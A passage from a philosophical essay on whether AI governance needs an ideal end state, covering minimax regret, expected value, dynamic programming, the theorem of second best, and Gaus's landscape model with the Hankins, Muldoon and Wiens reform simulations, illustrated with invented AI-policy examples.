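Counting the views under which each policy does well enough would prevent any single view from deciding the matter, but the count would depend on how the government divided the views. If it split "rapid abundance" into separate views for medicine, energy and wealth, the count for policies that speed up AI would rise by two. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a similar problem with counting possible futures. Saying that a policy succeeds in most of them seems to treat them as equally likely, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

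### Comparing scores across views

The rule also assumes that a point means the same thing under every view. Suppose we multiply all the scores for a permanent limit and a long reflection by 0.4. Supporters of those end states still rank the policies in the same order, and the gaps between policies keep the same proportions. But A's largest regret falls to 24, while C's remains 25, so the rule now selects A.

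Adding ten points to every score under one view would change nothing, because regret is the difference between two scores under the same view. Comparing regret across views therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. That unit is hard to define. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence would destroy everything of value, and another thinks delay would let millions die of curable diseases. Each can say which policy they prefer and how strongly, but neither has an obvious way to compare 60 points on their own scale with 60 points on the other's.

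A government could instead score the best policy under each view at 100 and the worst at 0. It would still choose C, whose largest regret would be about 42. But someone who thinks the choice hardly matters would then have as much influence as someone who thinks everyone's life depends on it. Analysts can also measure regret as a percentage of the best score. That removes the problem of units, but the result could change if people gave a score of zero to extinction instead of to the world as it is today.

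### When no policy is robust

The minimax regret rule always selects a policy, so being selected doesn't show that a policy is robust. Suppose a supporter of a permanent limit decides that superintelligence will arrive before the inspectors are ready, and lowers her score for C from 60 to 20. C's largest regret becomes 50, which is still less than 60, so the rule would select C even though she considers it almost as bad as speeding up.

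Regret can also be small when every outcome is terrible. If a view gives all three policies a score below 5, none of them can have a regret above 5 under that view. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. For disasters on this scale, they favor judging policies by a fixed standard rather than by comparison with the alternatives.

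Another objection to regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Suppose officials judge two policies under two views. Licensing AI companies scores 60 under the first view and 50 under the second, and making them report accidents scores 40 and 75. The largest regrets are 25 for licensing and 20 for reporting, so the officials choose reporting. Then someone proposes a total ban, which scores 80 and 0. The officials reject the ban, but it raises the largest regret for reporting to 40 while licensing stays at 25. They would now choose licensing, although they have learned nothing new about either policy.

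A fixed standard avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. They apply the standard to uncertainty about facts and set aside disagreement about values, but we can try it on the three AI policies. If a score of 60 is good enough, C is acceptable under all three views, B under two and A under one. If the standard is 70, B is acceptable under two views and C only under the long reflection, so B wins, but no policy is acceptable under all three. The government then has to compromise, look for a new policy or decide between the views.

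### How far to go

Agreeing on the direction of a policy doesn't settle how far to take it. Suppose one government would spend 2 per cent of its research budget on AI safety and another would spend 7 per cent. Both might accept that superintelligence is a reason to spend more, and still disagree about whether 5 per cent is enough. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their list of desirable qualities is incomplete and that turning it into concrete policies requires further work. Part of that work is deciding how much of each quality to want, which brings back the original disagreements.

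The directions can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want progress to be fast enough for people alive now to benefit, but they also want developers to be cautious. Someone who hopes superintelligence will save her from dying of old age may accept more risk to get it sooner, while someone who cares mainly about what humanity eventually achieves may accept a delay of several decades. Bostrom and colleagues say the weight people give to speed depends on their values. So the vector field doesn't give people a shared direction on whether to speed up or slow down, which is the choice that divides them most.

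A similar conflict arises over power. Conditional stabilization might require a single authority strong enough to act, but Bostrom and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating power more than necessary. These two aims can support a range of policies, depending on how much weight each one gets. To set those weights, people have to say how much freedom they would give up for how much safety.

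## Why ranking outcomes does not yet choose a policy

A government that knew how much freedom it would give up for how much safety could rank every outcome, but it still couldn't pick one. Governments choose policies, and a policy may lead to any of several outcomes. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when consequences are uncertain, usually compare policies by their expected value. This is the average value of the outcomes a policy might lead to, weighted by how likely each one is. If v(o) is the value of outcome o, the expected value of policy a is

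EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

where the sum covers every outcome in O. Suppose there are four outcomes and three policies, with these invented values and probabilities:

| Outcome | Value | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 80 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mediocre | 30 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | | **36** | **57** | **50** |

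P1 might be a race to build superintelligence and use it to create an ideal society. It is the only policy that could bring about the best outcome, but it has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Someone who chose a policy only by whether it aimed at the ideal would choose P1, which is the worst of the three.

Neither P2 nor P3 can lead to the best outcome, so its value has no effect on the choice between them. Moving from P3 to P2 shifts 20 percentage points of probability from mediocre to good, and 10 points from mediocre to catastrophe. P2 is therefore better as long as the gain in value from mediocre to good is more than half the loss from mediocre to catastrophe. Here the gain is 50 and the loss is 30. A government can compare the two without knowing what the best outcome would be like, so it can make a well-grounded choice without a target. This refutes Necessity, which says that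 nobody can make such a choice without one.

The best outcome does matter when some policy might reach it. Let B be its value. P1 beats P2 if

0.3B + 6 > 57

which is true when B is greater than 170. Only the relative sizes of these values matter, so this is the same as saying that the good outcome is worth less than about 47 per cent of the best one. MacAskill thinks that even a peaceful and prosperous world might fall well below that. To choose between P1 and P2, then, people need some view of how good the best outcome could be. But a rough limit may be enough. If they are confident that B is below 170, they can choose P2 without deciding whether it is 100 or 150.

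### Same target, different policies

Two people can share a target and every forecast and still reasonably choose different policies. Suppose one official values the good outcome at 80, as in the table, and another values it at 40. They agree on the other three values and all the probabilities, and they rank the four outcomes in the same order. But the second official's expected values are 36 for P1, 33 for P2 and 34 for P3, so she would choose P1, which the first official considers the worst of the three policies. If both valuations are reasonable, Sufficiency is false.

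The example also shows that even a complete ranking of outcomes and all the forecasts may not be enough to choose a policy, because the officials also need to know how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking is enough only in easier cases. Suppose better security at AI companies would cut P2's chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent and raise its chance of a mediocre outcome by the same amount. Both officials would prefer this version of P2 to the original, because it makes the worst outcome less likely and a better one more likely, and changes nothing else.

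Small disagreements about the forecasts can have a similar effect. If about 9 percentage points of P2's probability moved from good to catastrophe, P3 would have the higher expected value. The officials could spend years discussing the ideal society when they actually disagreed about how often a safety method fails.

Some people would also reject the rule of maximising expected value. An official might refuse to accept any avoidable chance of catastrophe, and so choose P3 even if she agreed with every number in the table. Decision theorists often respond that the value of an outcome should already reflect how much someone would risk to get it. On that view, she should give catastrophe a value far below zero. P3 has a higher expected value than P2 when that value is below −70.

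### Counting what happens next

The table treats each outcome as final, but most policies lead to a situation in which people have to choose again. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a method for such problems in the 1950s. It values a situation, or state, by adding what people gain now to what they can expect afterwards:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, r(s, a) is the gain during the present period, and s′ is a state that might come next. The sum is the action's continuation value, the expected value of everything after the present period. The formula is recursive because a state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it. People can solve it by starting with the last decision and working backwards.

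Suppose a government can speed up AI development or slow it down. Speeding up yields 10 now and 30 later, with no further choice. Slowing down yields 4 now, but the government can then choose between a sure 30 and a gamble worth 56 on average, such as a 70 per cent chance of 80 and a 30 per cent chance of nothing.

- Speeding up: 10 + 30 = 40
- Slowing down: 4 + max(30, 56) = 60

If the government considered only the present period, it would speed up, because 10 is more than 4, but it should slow down once it also considers the later choice. As in Robeyns's example, the government has to look beyond the first step, but not all the way to the ideal.

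The delay is worth even more if researchers can use it to find out whether the gamble would succeed. The government would then gamble only when doing so would yield 80, and otherwise take the sure 30. The expected total would rise from 60 to 4 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 69, so the government should give up at most 9 to get the information.

The formula also assumes that whoever makes the later choice will choose well. If later officials always took the sure 30, slowing down would be worth only 34, and speeding up would be better. More generally, if q is the probability that they take the gamble when they have learned nothing new, slowing down is worth 34 + 26q, which beats speeding up only if q is above about 23 per cent.

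Estlund (2014) discusses a similar problem in *Utopophobia*, using a case invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a request to review a manuscript and then write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will put it off and inconvenience everyone, so he should decline. A government that expects its successors to waste a delay may be in the same position.

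Continuation values also affect the choice between P1 and P2. Suppose the good outcome isn't final, and a society that reaches it has an even chance of later becoming the best one and otherwise stays as it is. The good outcome is then worth 0.5B + 40, and the expected values are

- P1: 0.3B + 6
- P2: 0.6 × (0.5B + 40) + 9 = 0.3B + 33

P2 is now ahead by 27 however large B is, because it is just as likely as P1 to end in the best outcome and much less likely to end in catastrophe. This is the strongest version of the argument for aiming at an intermediate state, but it depends on the good society being able to improve. If that society's institutions were likely to become permanent, P1 would again be ahead for a large enough B.

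A supporter of fixing the end state first could object that the calculation has to stop somewhere, so people need to value the states where it stops. That is true, but they need values for all the final states their policies might lead to, including the bad ones, and a description of the best state supplies at most one. They can also stop the calculation earlier. Chess programs, for example, usually search a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how strong each resulting position is. An official could similarly look ten years ahead and estimate how safe the world would be and whether people could still correct their mistakes. Both her estimates and her picture of the ideal might be wrong.

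### Resembling the best and being nearly as good

Sen argues that people who know what the best society would be like can't avoid these calculations by choosing the available option closest to it, because "closest" can mean either most similar or most nearly as good. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) quotes his example of a person who prefers red wine to white, but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. The mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does, but this person likes it least.

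The philosopher Robert Goodin makes a similar point about cars. If you can't have the new silver Rolls-Royce you want, you might prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the three features you wanted and the Mercedes has none. Counting matching features would wrongly favour the Ford, but this mistake is easy to avoid by giving more weight to the make than to the colour.

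Weights don't help when the value of one feature depends on another. Suppose the ideal arrangement for powerful AI has two features: developers publish their models for anyone to use, and society has strong defences against misuse. These invented values show how good each combination is:

| | Strong defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| **Published models** | 100 | 20 |
| **Restricted models** | 70 | 50 |

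A government with weak defences and restricted models has neither feature of the ideal. Publishing the models would give it one of them but lower the value from 50 to 20. No fixed weight for publication would lead to the right choice in every case, because publication adds 30 when defences are strong and subtracts 30 when they are weak.

Estlund discusses the same problem in the design of institutions. If people were much more impartial than they are, a society might do better without some of the ways victims of injustice can claim compensation, because these could encourage people to think of themselves as victims. But abolishing them could be disastrous with people as they are. He also compares reform to surgery. A surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, but she shouldn't make it if she isn't going to sew it up.

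In his 2020 book, also called *Utopophobia*, Estlund uses the name "fallacy of approximation" for the assumption that if an ideal is good, getting closer to it must also be good. In one of his examples, a patient has three pills to take together, and taking only two might be worse than taking none. He still thinks an account of justice can be correct even if nobody will ever live up to it, and that the danger of acting on part of it doesn't make it false. The fallacy is to infer what people should do now from what would be best if they did everything the ideal requires.

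### The theorem of second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that approximating an ideal can fail even when it seems safe. If an economy can't meet all the conditions for perfectly competitive markets, meeting as many as possible isn't necessarily best, although the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics had seemed to suggest it was.

Lipsey and Lancaster began with someone who chooses quantities x₁ to xₙ in order to maximise F, subject to a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 on which combinations are possible. In the economic version, the quantities are goods, F is social welfare, and G describes what the economy can produce. Let F_i be the welfare gained from slightly more of good i, and let G_i be what producing it uses up. At the optimum,

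F_i / F_n = G_i / G_n

for every good i. The left side is how much of good n would make up for losing a little of good i. The right side is how much more of good n the economy could produce if it made that much less of good i. If the two differed, producers could increase welfare by making more of one good and less of the other.

Suppose that something prevents this condition from holding for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is a fixed number other than 1. The best allocation that is still possible then has to satisfy a different condition for each good:

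F_i / F_n = (G_i / G_n) × (1 + μH_i / βG_i) / (1 + μH_n / βG_n)

Here β and μ reflect how strongly the production limit and the new constraint restrict welfare, and H_i is the effect of slightly more of good i on the new constraint. Unless the last fraction equals 1, the original condition for good i is no longer the right one. Wiens quotes Lipsey and Lancaster, who write that the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

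The theorem has conditions of its own:

- The quantities can vary gradually, and small changes in them have small effects on welfare. Sudden interactions, such as those between Estlund's pills, are therefore a different problem.
- There are tradeoffs between the quantities, so getting more of one means giving up some of another.
- The obstacle changes the ratio for at least one pair of goods. If a bad harvest simply left less to share, the original conditions would still describe the best allocation.
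- F and G are not separable. Roughly, separability means that what happens to good 1 has no effect on how people should trade off the other goods. Economists have shown that the original conditions remain correct in that special case, but Wiens cites their view that it would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products.

Economists often illustrate the theorem with a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose buyers will take Q units of a product at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 30 of pollution damage, which the company doesn't pay for. The ideal output is 50 units, because at that point buyers value another unit at exactly its full cost of 50. A monopoly makes the most profit by selling 40 units, while competing companies would lower the price to 20 and sell 80. If we subtract production costs and pollution damage from what the product is worth to buyers, the net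 benefits are:

| Arrangement | Output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 1,200 |
| Competition | 80 | 800 |

The ideal includes both competition and making polluters pay. But if a government can't make polluters pay, breaking up the monopoly would reduce the net benefit by a third. The monopoly limits its sales to raise its profit, which offsets the incentive to overproduce when pollution is free.

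The same argument could apply to AI companies that don't pay for the risks they impose on others. Breaking up a dominant company might lead its successors to take more risks, and a regulator who knew only that competition was part of the ideal might not expect this. But monopoly isn't always better. In the pollution example, competition would be better even without a tax if the damage were less than 20 per unit. The calculation also leaves out the political power of a large company, which may be the main reason for breaking it up.

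### How far the theorem reaches

Wiens argues that the theorem affects principles as well as the choice of institutions, though many philosophers have thought it affects only the latter. His reason is that Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematics applies to any problem of maximising something under constraints. He applies it to the overall value of a society, which depends on the society's freedom, equality and security. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it shouldn't necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security either. An ideal might therefore be a poor guide to how much surveillance of AI developers to accept while a few of them hold most of the wealth.

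This doesn't mean that people should always move away from an ideal they can't reach. The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* points out that the theorem is about ratios. It doesn't show that the best attainable society will differ from the ideal one in every quantity, and it shows little about whether people should generally try to get close to the ideal. In the monopoly example, the better of the two attainable outputs is also closer to the ideal output. It would be a mistake to judge closeness by counting how many conditions of the ideal the economy meets.

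In *Assessing ideal theories*, Wiens similarly argues that the theorem doesn't refute the general view that reformers should aim at the features of an ideally just society. But it does require ideal theorists to investigate causes and compare alternatives, which many of them have left to others.

People who still want to rank options by their distance from the ideal could measure that distance by what matters, such as how much net benefit society loses. The monopoly would then fall short by 50 and competition by 450, which is the right order. But the ideal cancels out of this comparison, as Everest did when we compared two lower mountains.

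A target outcome can help compare policies when the best amount of something lies between too little and too much. A doctor judges a patient's temperature by how far it is from about 37 degrees, because a temperature far above or below that can kill. The amount of human approval required for an AI system's actions might have a similar optimum, since too little is dangerous and too much makes the system useless. Knowing that optimum would help a company judge its present rules, as long as nothing else changed. If the system became more reliable, the right amount of approval would probably change.

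### Whether an ideal adds any information

In 2015 Wiens made a more general argument that ideals are uninformative both as targets and as benchmarks. Philosophers identify an ideal by comparing possible societies under favourable assumptions and selecting the best one. They must already have basic values, such as liberty and well-being, to compare them. He argued that they can't use the resulting principles to decide which society to bring about when the favourable assumptions are false, or how to rank the imperfect societies they could actually have.

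Wiens used Rawls's difference principle as an illustration. He described two societies that both protect basic liberties and equality of opportunity, but in one the worst-off have slightly more and inequality is much greater. Rawls's principles rank that society higher, which Wiens found hard to accept given the values behind Rawls's theory. The example is weak evidence, because a follower of Rawls could accept the ranking, especially since Rawls counted the social conditions for self-respect among the things the worst-off should have.

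In a 2022 reply, the philosophers Eva Erman and Niklas Möller objected that people usually can't tell which feasible society is morally best without a moral or political theory. They argued that if that theory is the ideal theory itself, the ideal theory is informative after all. They offered Rawls's two principles as a counterexample, since someone could use them both to describe the ideal and to rank societies. They also suggested that the process of working out an ideal theory could be useful even if its content was not.

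In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again*, Wiens (2022) admits that their criticisms are largely correct and rebuilds the argument. He distinguishes an evaluative standard, which sets out which basic values matter and how much, from a theory, a set of principles that a society could put into practice. If Rawls's principles were both, the reason to accept them would be that a society governed by those principles best satisfies those same principles, which would persuade nobody who doubted them. Rawls instead argued that such a society would best serve people's interests in liberty, equality, welfare and other things, so he had a separate standard.

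The revised argument about targets compares the best society under the theorist's favourable assumptions, which follows a set of principles called T*, with the best feasible society, which follows a set called T̂. Wiens assumes that the best feasible society is the appropriate long-term objective. For example, if a theorist assumes that every AI developer obeys the safety rules, her T* might let developers report their own failures, while T̂ might require inspectors who can enter their data centres.

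If people could put T* into practice, it would be the right long-term objective only if it were the same as T̂, the principles of the best feasible society. To check that, they would have to identify that society and its principles. But then they would already know T̂, and T* would add nothing. If they couldn't put T* into practice, they might look for the most similar set of principles that they could. They would still have to check whether that set was T̂, so T* would again add nothing.

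His argument about benchmarks relies on the fact that the right tradeoff between values can depend on circumstances. A government might be justified in restricting some freedoms to reduce extreme inequality, but not in imposing the same restrictions on a society that is already fairly equal. T* contains the right tradeoffs for favourable conditions. People have to study unfavourable conditions directly to know whether the same tradeoffs are right there, and after that they no longer need T*.

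Both arguments leave some role for an ideal. Wiens accepts that people can use one to check their standards for imperfect societies, because those standards should also give the right answers about ideal ones. If an official's scoring system ranked a society with constant surveillance above an equally safe and prosperous one without it, she would know the system was missing something. Wiens also thinks Erman and Möller may be right to compare ideals with scientific models, which help people explore what their concepts imply.

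### Where the argument can fail

An ideal theorist might object that the best feasible society couldn't be better than the best one under her favourable assumptions, because ideal theory is supposed to find the upper limit of what people can achieve. Wiens replies that circumstances better than today's aren't necessarily better than every feasible alternative, so she would have to compare them. But she could avoid the problem by looking for the best feasible society from the start, which would make her ideal T̂ by definition. Wiens's argument therefore counts only against targets that people choose while ignoring feasibility.

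Wiens's test of whether an ideal is informative may also be too strict. A fingerprint is redundant to a detective who already knows who committed the crime, but it may have helped her find out. Similarly, T* might be evidence about T̂ for people who can't examine every feasible society. Wiens is right that if they can't identify the best feasible society, they can't establish that T* describes it, but evidence can be useful without being conclusive. The theorem of second best is a better reason for caution, because it gives grounds to doubt that the principles of the ideal society will resemble those of the best feasible one.

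The argument doesn't show that people should aim at the best feasible society either. Wiens distinguishes the principles people should realise from those they should try to realise, and says that trying for something else might be more effective. Anyone who thinks people should try to realise an ideal has to compare the likely results of doing so with those of pursuing other aims. For example, P1's best outcome is feasible, since the policy has a 30 per cent chance of reaching it, but P2 is still the better choice given the values in the table.

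## What models show about small improvements and distant ideals

Nobody can rerun history to compare pursuing an ideal with pursuing something else, but philosophers have built models in which imaginary societies move between possible arrangements. The best known comes from *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus.

### Gaus's landscape

Sen and Simmons had already compared justice to height, and Gaus made the comparison exact. Each point in his landscape is a possible social arrangement, and its height represents how just that arrangement would be. Arrangements with similar institutions are close together. Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that this similarity is purely descriptive, so two societies with almost the same laws might differ greatly in justice.

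They are more likely to differ if institutions interact strongly. Gaus used a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed for genes, in which each of N features interacts with K others. If K is 0, each feature's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the others. People are then sure to reach the highest point by improving one feature at a time, because there is only one peak, as on Mount Fuji.

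Suppose there are N yes-or-no features. If K is N − 1, every feature interacts with every other, and changing one can change the total by any amount. The landscape then has many local peaks, which are arrangements that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. Each arrangement has N neighbours that differ from it in one feature, so it has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being higher than all of them. The average number of local peaks is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1), or about 93 for ten features.

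Gaus argued that people need to know where the ideal is only if the landscape is moderately rugged. If it has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, they can reach the ideal by making one improvement after another. In the most rugged landscapes, being close to the ideal has little value because the arrangement next to it might be terrible.

In one of Gaus's examples, a society has to decide how to supply public goods, supply private goods, distribute incomes and allocate jobs. It can leave each decision to markets, officials or voters, which gives 81 possible arrangements. At present officials supply the public goods and markets do the rest, and the society scores 50 for justice. In the ideal, which scores 100, markets supply private goods and voters decide everything else.

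Letting voters decide about public goods would bring the society closer to this ideal. But if the rich can buy influence over elections, the score might fall to 40. Putting officials in charge of incomes might raise it to 60, but Gaus treats this as a move away from the ideal because it gives power to experts instead of voters. The society faces what Gaus calls "The Choice" between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal.

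The ideal is less certain because people know more about arrangements close to their own. Economists can compare their predictions about a higher minimum wage with what happens and correct their models. They can't do this for a society with almost entirely different institutions, where a mistake about one institution leads to mistakes about the others that depend on it. Gaus expected that people who got closer to their ideal would almost certainly revise it, and might find that the best arrangement was one they had already left.

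Suppose that if the society moves to 40, it goes on to reach 100 with probability p and otherwise stays at 40. Its average final score is then 40 + 60p, which is more than 60 only if p is above one third. So supporters of the ideal need grounds for thinking that p is above one third, though they don't need certainty. Such grounds are especially hard to find for a society after superintelligence, which could differ from ours in nearly every institution.

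The example also depends on how Gaus measures distance. If we count the decisions that the society makes differently from the ideal, there are three now and would still be three if officials distributed incomes, so the improvement to 60 takes the society no farther from the ideal.

### Whether people have to choose

Räikkä (2017), in *Gaus on Ideal Justice*, argues that people can often try to remove an injustice while also looking for the best way to cope with it in the meantime. He imagines a head teacher who sets up one committee to end bullying and another to deal with cases as they arise. Neither finishes its work, because the school can't pay for enough meetings. The two aims seem to conflict only because the school is short of money.

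In another of Räikkä's cases, one organisation campaigns to criminalise a religious sect's cruelty to children, while a second tries to persuade the sect to treat them less badly. The second partly succeeds, and the public loses interest in a ban. Räikkä says the organisations should have coordinated, but that seems unlikely to remove the conflict, since helping the children would still make a ban seem less urgent. He admits that better conditions in refugee camps might similarly weaken the campaign to abolish them. AI companies' voluntary safety tests could have the same effect on support for a binding law. Räikkä leaves open whether people pursuing larger social ideals can also avoid choosing between the ideal and smaller improvements.

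In *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, Neufeld and Watson object that Gaus gives few real examples, mostly twentieth-century communist movements. They consider reforms that followers of Rawls might support in the United States, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. Each seems both to be an improvement in itself and to bring the country closer to Rawls's "property-owning democracy", in which many people own a share of the economy's capital.

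Gaus argued that when enough institutions interact, local improvement and the ideal will almost certainly conflict somewhere. He and his critics could both be right, because the two may not conflict over the next reform. People therefore have to check each case.

Neufeld and Watson also think an ideal can help on a smooth slope. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls might support the same reforms at first and disagree later, so someone undecided between the two theories might want to compare the societies they lead to before starting. But that person is still choosing how to measure height, and the landscape model assumes that choice has already been made.

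Wiens worries that the metaphor draws attention to the routes between societies and away from the reasons for calling one society better than another. Gaus replied that a formal model can leave its original metaphor behind, as game theory did with board games about war. Wiens thinks formal models leave things out too. This one takes each society's score as given, so studying the routes can't settle a disagreement about values.

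### The simulations

Gaus's argument doesn't show how often people get stuck when they make whichever small change improves things, or how much they lose as a result. In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) used computer simulations to estimate both.

Their landscape is a grid of 33 by 33 squares, each representing a possible society. One direction might measure how many people share political power, and the other how centralised the economy is. Opposite edges join, so nobody gets stuck at the edge. A program places an odd number of peaks, from 1 to 19, at random and makes one of them the highest. It then gives each remaining square a value, with no sudden jumps between neighbours, and all the values stay fixed.

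The simulated societies, or agents, move one square at a time in any of eight directions. They follow one of three rules:

- Ideal-oriented agents know where the highest peak is. They look at the three neighbouring squares closest to it and move to the most valuable of the three.
- Problem-solving agents move to the most valuable of all eight neighbours, and stop when none is better than where they are.
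- Random agents have a 90 per cent chance of moving to a random neighbour and a 10 per cent chance of stopping. They always stop if they reach the ideal.

No agent plans a whole route to the ideal, although Robeyns would like reformers to do so. Hankins and colleagues consider such planning unrealistic because most squares have hundreds of millions of possible paths to the ideal.

In the first experiment, agents could move anywhere. The researchers created 500 landscapes for each of the ten peak counts and started 250 agents of each kind at random places in every landscape, or 1.25 million of each kind in total. For the second experiment, they removed between 3 and 39 per cent of the squares at random, to represent societies that nobody could create in practice. An ideal-oriented agent now had to stop if all three squares ahead of it were missing. This experiment used 65,000 landscapes and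 16.25 million agents of each kind.

| Result (per cent) | Problem-solving, free movement | Ideal-oriented, free movement | Problem-solving, obstacles | Ideal-oriented, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that reach the ideal | 35 | 100 | 31 | 67 |
| Average final value, compared with the ideal | 73 | 100 | 70 | 79 |
| Steps that lead downward | 0 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| Share of the path below the starting value | 0 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
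| Agents that end below their starting value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

### Results with free movement

Ideal-oriented agents that can move freely always reach the ideal because their rule guarantees it. The more useful results are how much problem-solvers lose by stopping early and how much ideal-oriented agents sacrifice on the way.

The problem-solvers' average final value of 73 per cent includes the agents that reach the ideal, so the rest must average about 58 per cent. The results vary widely with the number of peaks. With one peak, 54 per cent of problem-solvers reach the ideal, but the average final value is only 59 per cent, so the rest must average about a tenth of the ideal's value. With nine or more peaks, only about 29 per cent reach the ideal, but the average final value rises to about 78 per cent.

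Some problem-solvers fail to reach the peak even when there is only one, because these landscapes have flat areas where a problem-solver finds no better neighbour and stops. A real government might try something new anyway, so this part of the loss comes from how simple the rule is.

About one in six of the ideal-oriented agents' steps lowers their value, and they spend about an eighth of the journey below their starting value. If each step takes a generation, roughly one generation in eight would live in worse conditions than the society started with. But the researchers didn't record how much worse, so these could be minor setbacks or disasters. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the average value along the path was nearly the same for both kinds of agent.

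### Results with obstacles

Obstacles affect the ideal-oriented agents much more. Of these agents, 98 per cent reach the ideal when 6 per cent of squares are missing, about 77 per cent when 18 per cent are missing, and 39 per cent when about a third are missing. The overall figure of 67 per cent therefore depends heavily on which levels of obstruction the researchers chose to include, and nobody knows which level is realistic.

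Ideal-oriented agents also do worse when they fail, ending at about 37 per cent of the ideal's value on average, compared with 56 per cent for problem-solvers that fail. When a third of the squares are missing, 13 per cent of ideal-oriented agents end up worse off than when they started.

Some of the agents that succeed also suffer heavy losses along the way. The researchers examined 100 ideal-oriented paths more closely, 78 of which reached the ideal. On 32 of those, the agent took more than three downward steps, and on average it spent a third of its steps below its starting value.

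Hankins and colleagues describe the two strategies as lotteries. Someone who pursues the ideal has about a 40 per cent chance of reaching it with only occasional losses, a 26 per cent chance of reaching it after substantial losses, and a one in three chance of never reaching it. A problem-solver has about a one in three chance of reaching the ideal, and otherwise stops at around half the ideal's value without ever losing value along the way.

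They add that a problem-solver never ends below 30 per cent of the ideal's value, but that figure is only the lowest result among 70 failed paths in a sample. The results for landscapes with one peak suggest that many problem-solvers end much lower.

The ideal-oriented agents still finish higher on average, at 79 per cent compared with 70. A government that cared only about the average final result would choose their strategy, but one determined not to end up worse off might not. The researchers say that choosing between the lotteries requires a moral judgement.

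The result also depends on what counts as pursuing an ideal. A hiker can walk around a lake and still be heading for the summit, but these agents cannot step sideways or backwards when the squares ahead are missing. Hankins and colleagues reply that unless an agent knows a complete route, it is hard to say that a step away from the ideal still pursues it. This is a difficulty for supporters of ideals, but some of the failures in the simulation come from the restriction on movement, and a more flexible rule might avoid them. The researchers suggest testing agents that pursue a series of provisional ideals within the range they can see.

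### What the model leaves out

The ideal-oriented agents always have the correct location of the ideal, which is a generous assumption for any plan about life after superintelligence. In the simulation, a random square has about 24 per cent of the ideal's value, so an agent that travelled to an entirely wrong target would end at about that value on average. If e is the chance of such a mistake, the average final value with free movement is 100 − 76e, which is below the problem-solvers' 73 per cent when e is more than about 36 per cent. A smaller mistake would reduce the final value less, because nearby squares have similar values.

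Each agent also moves independently, whereas the actions of one AI company or government affect the others. A government might accept a temporary loss because it expects to take the next step too. If a rival country then changes everyone's circumstances, the government may be left with the loss and unable to take that step.

The agents in this model have unlimited time. On this grid, the ideal is 11 moves away on average, and only about 27 per cent of starting points are within eight moves of it. If superintelligence made the existing arrangement permanent after eight moves, most ideal-oriented agents would not have reached the ideal, and some would be worse off than when they started. A problem-solver could also be interrupted, but never at a point worse than its start. A short deadline therefore makes it more important for every step to be acceptable.

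The model also leaves out lock-in, where an arrangement becomes permanent. A problem-solver stops at a local peak because its rule allows no further move, but a successor with a different rule could climb down and try another route. Lock-in would prevent that. Suppose an agent can move to a permanent society worth 60, or to one worth 55 that has an even chance of later improving to 80 and otherwise stays the same. A problem-solver would choose the first, although the second is worth 67.5 on average. The ideal-oriented rule has the same fault, since it also compares only the present values of neighbouring squares, and it might lead an agent into a permanent arrangement just short of the ideal.

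Searching locally is therefore much riskier when some steps are irreversible. To do it well, people need to consider both how good each step is and what they could still change after taking it.

Lock-in is also more likely on longer routes. If each step had a 3 per cent chance of making the current arrangement permanent, an agent would have about a 72 per cent chance of completing 11 steps.

### Experiments as a third strategy

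Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, rejects both problem-solving and aiming for a distant ideal. He thinks problem-solvers give too little thought to how reforms affect each other and what they make possible later. He also thinks nobody can reliably tell which distant societies are feasible, which of those is most just, and which reforms would lead to it.

He adds that adopting one of the ideal's institutions can make a country less likely to adopt the rest. The reform may provoke a backlash, as the American ban on alcohol did, or create an interest group strong enough to block the next reform. Gaus's landscape model leaves out this difficulty because, in the model, a society that becomes more similar to the ideal is making progress towards it.

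Barrett proposes that reformers instead try to make institutions "better at getting better". Such institutions would let people try many promising solutions, keep only those that work, and learn from both the successes and the failures. For example, countries could try different rules for reporting AI accidents and compare the results. As with Sen's comparisons, reformers would need a standard for judging success but no picture of the ideal.

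In *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) argue that experiments can also help people learn which goals are worth pursuing. They warn that experiments might not produce relevant information, and that people might not run the most informative ones or act on the results. For instance, an AI company has little reason to run a test that might show its most profitable product is unsafe.

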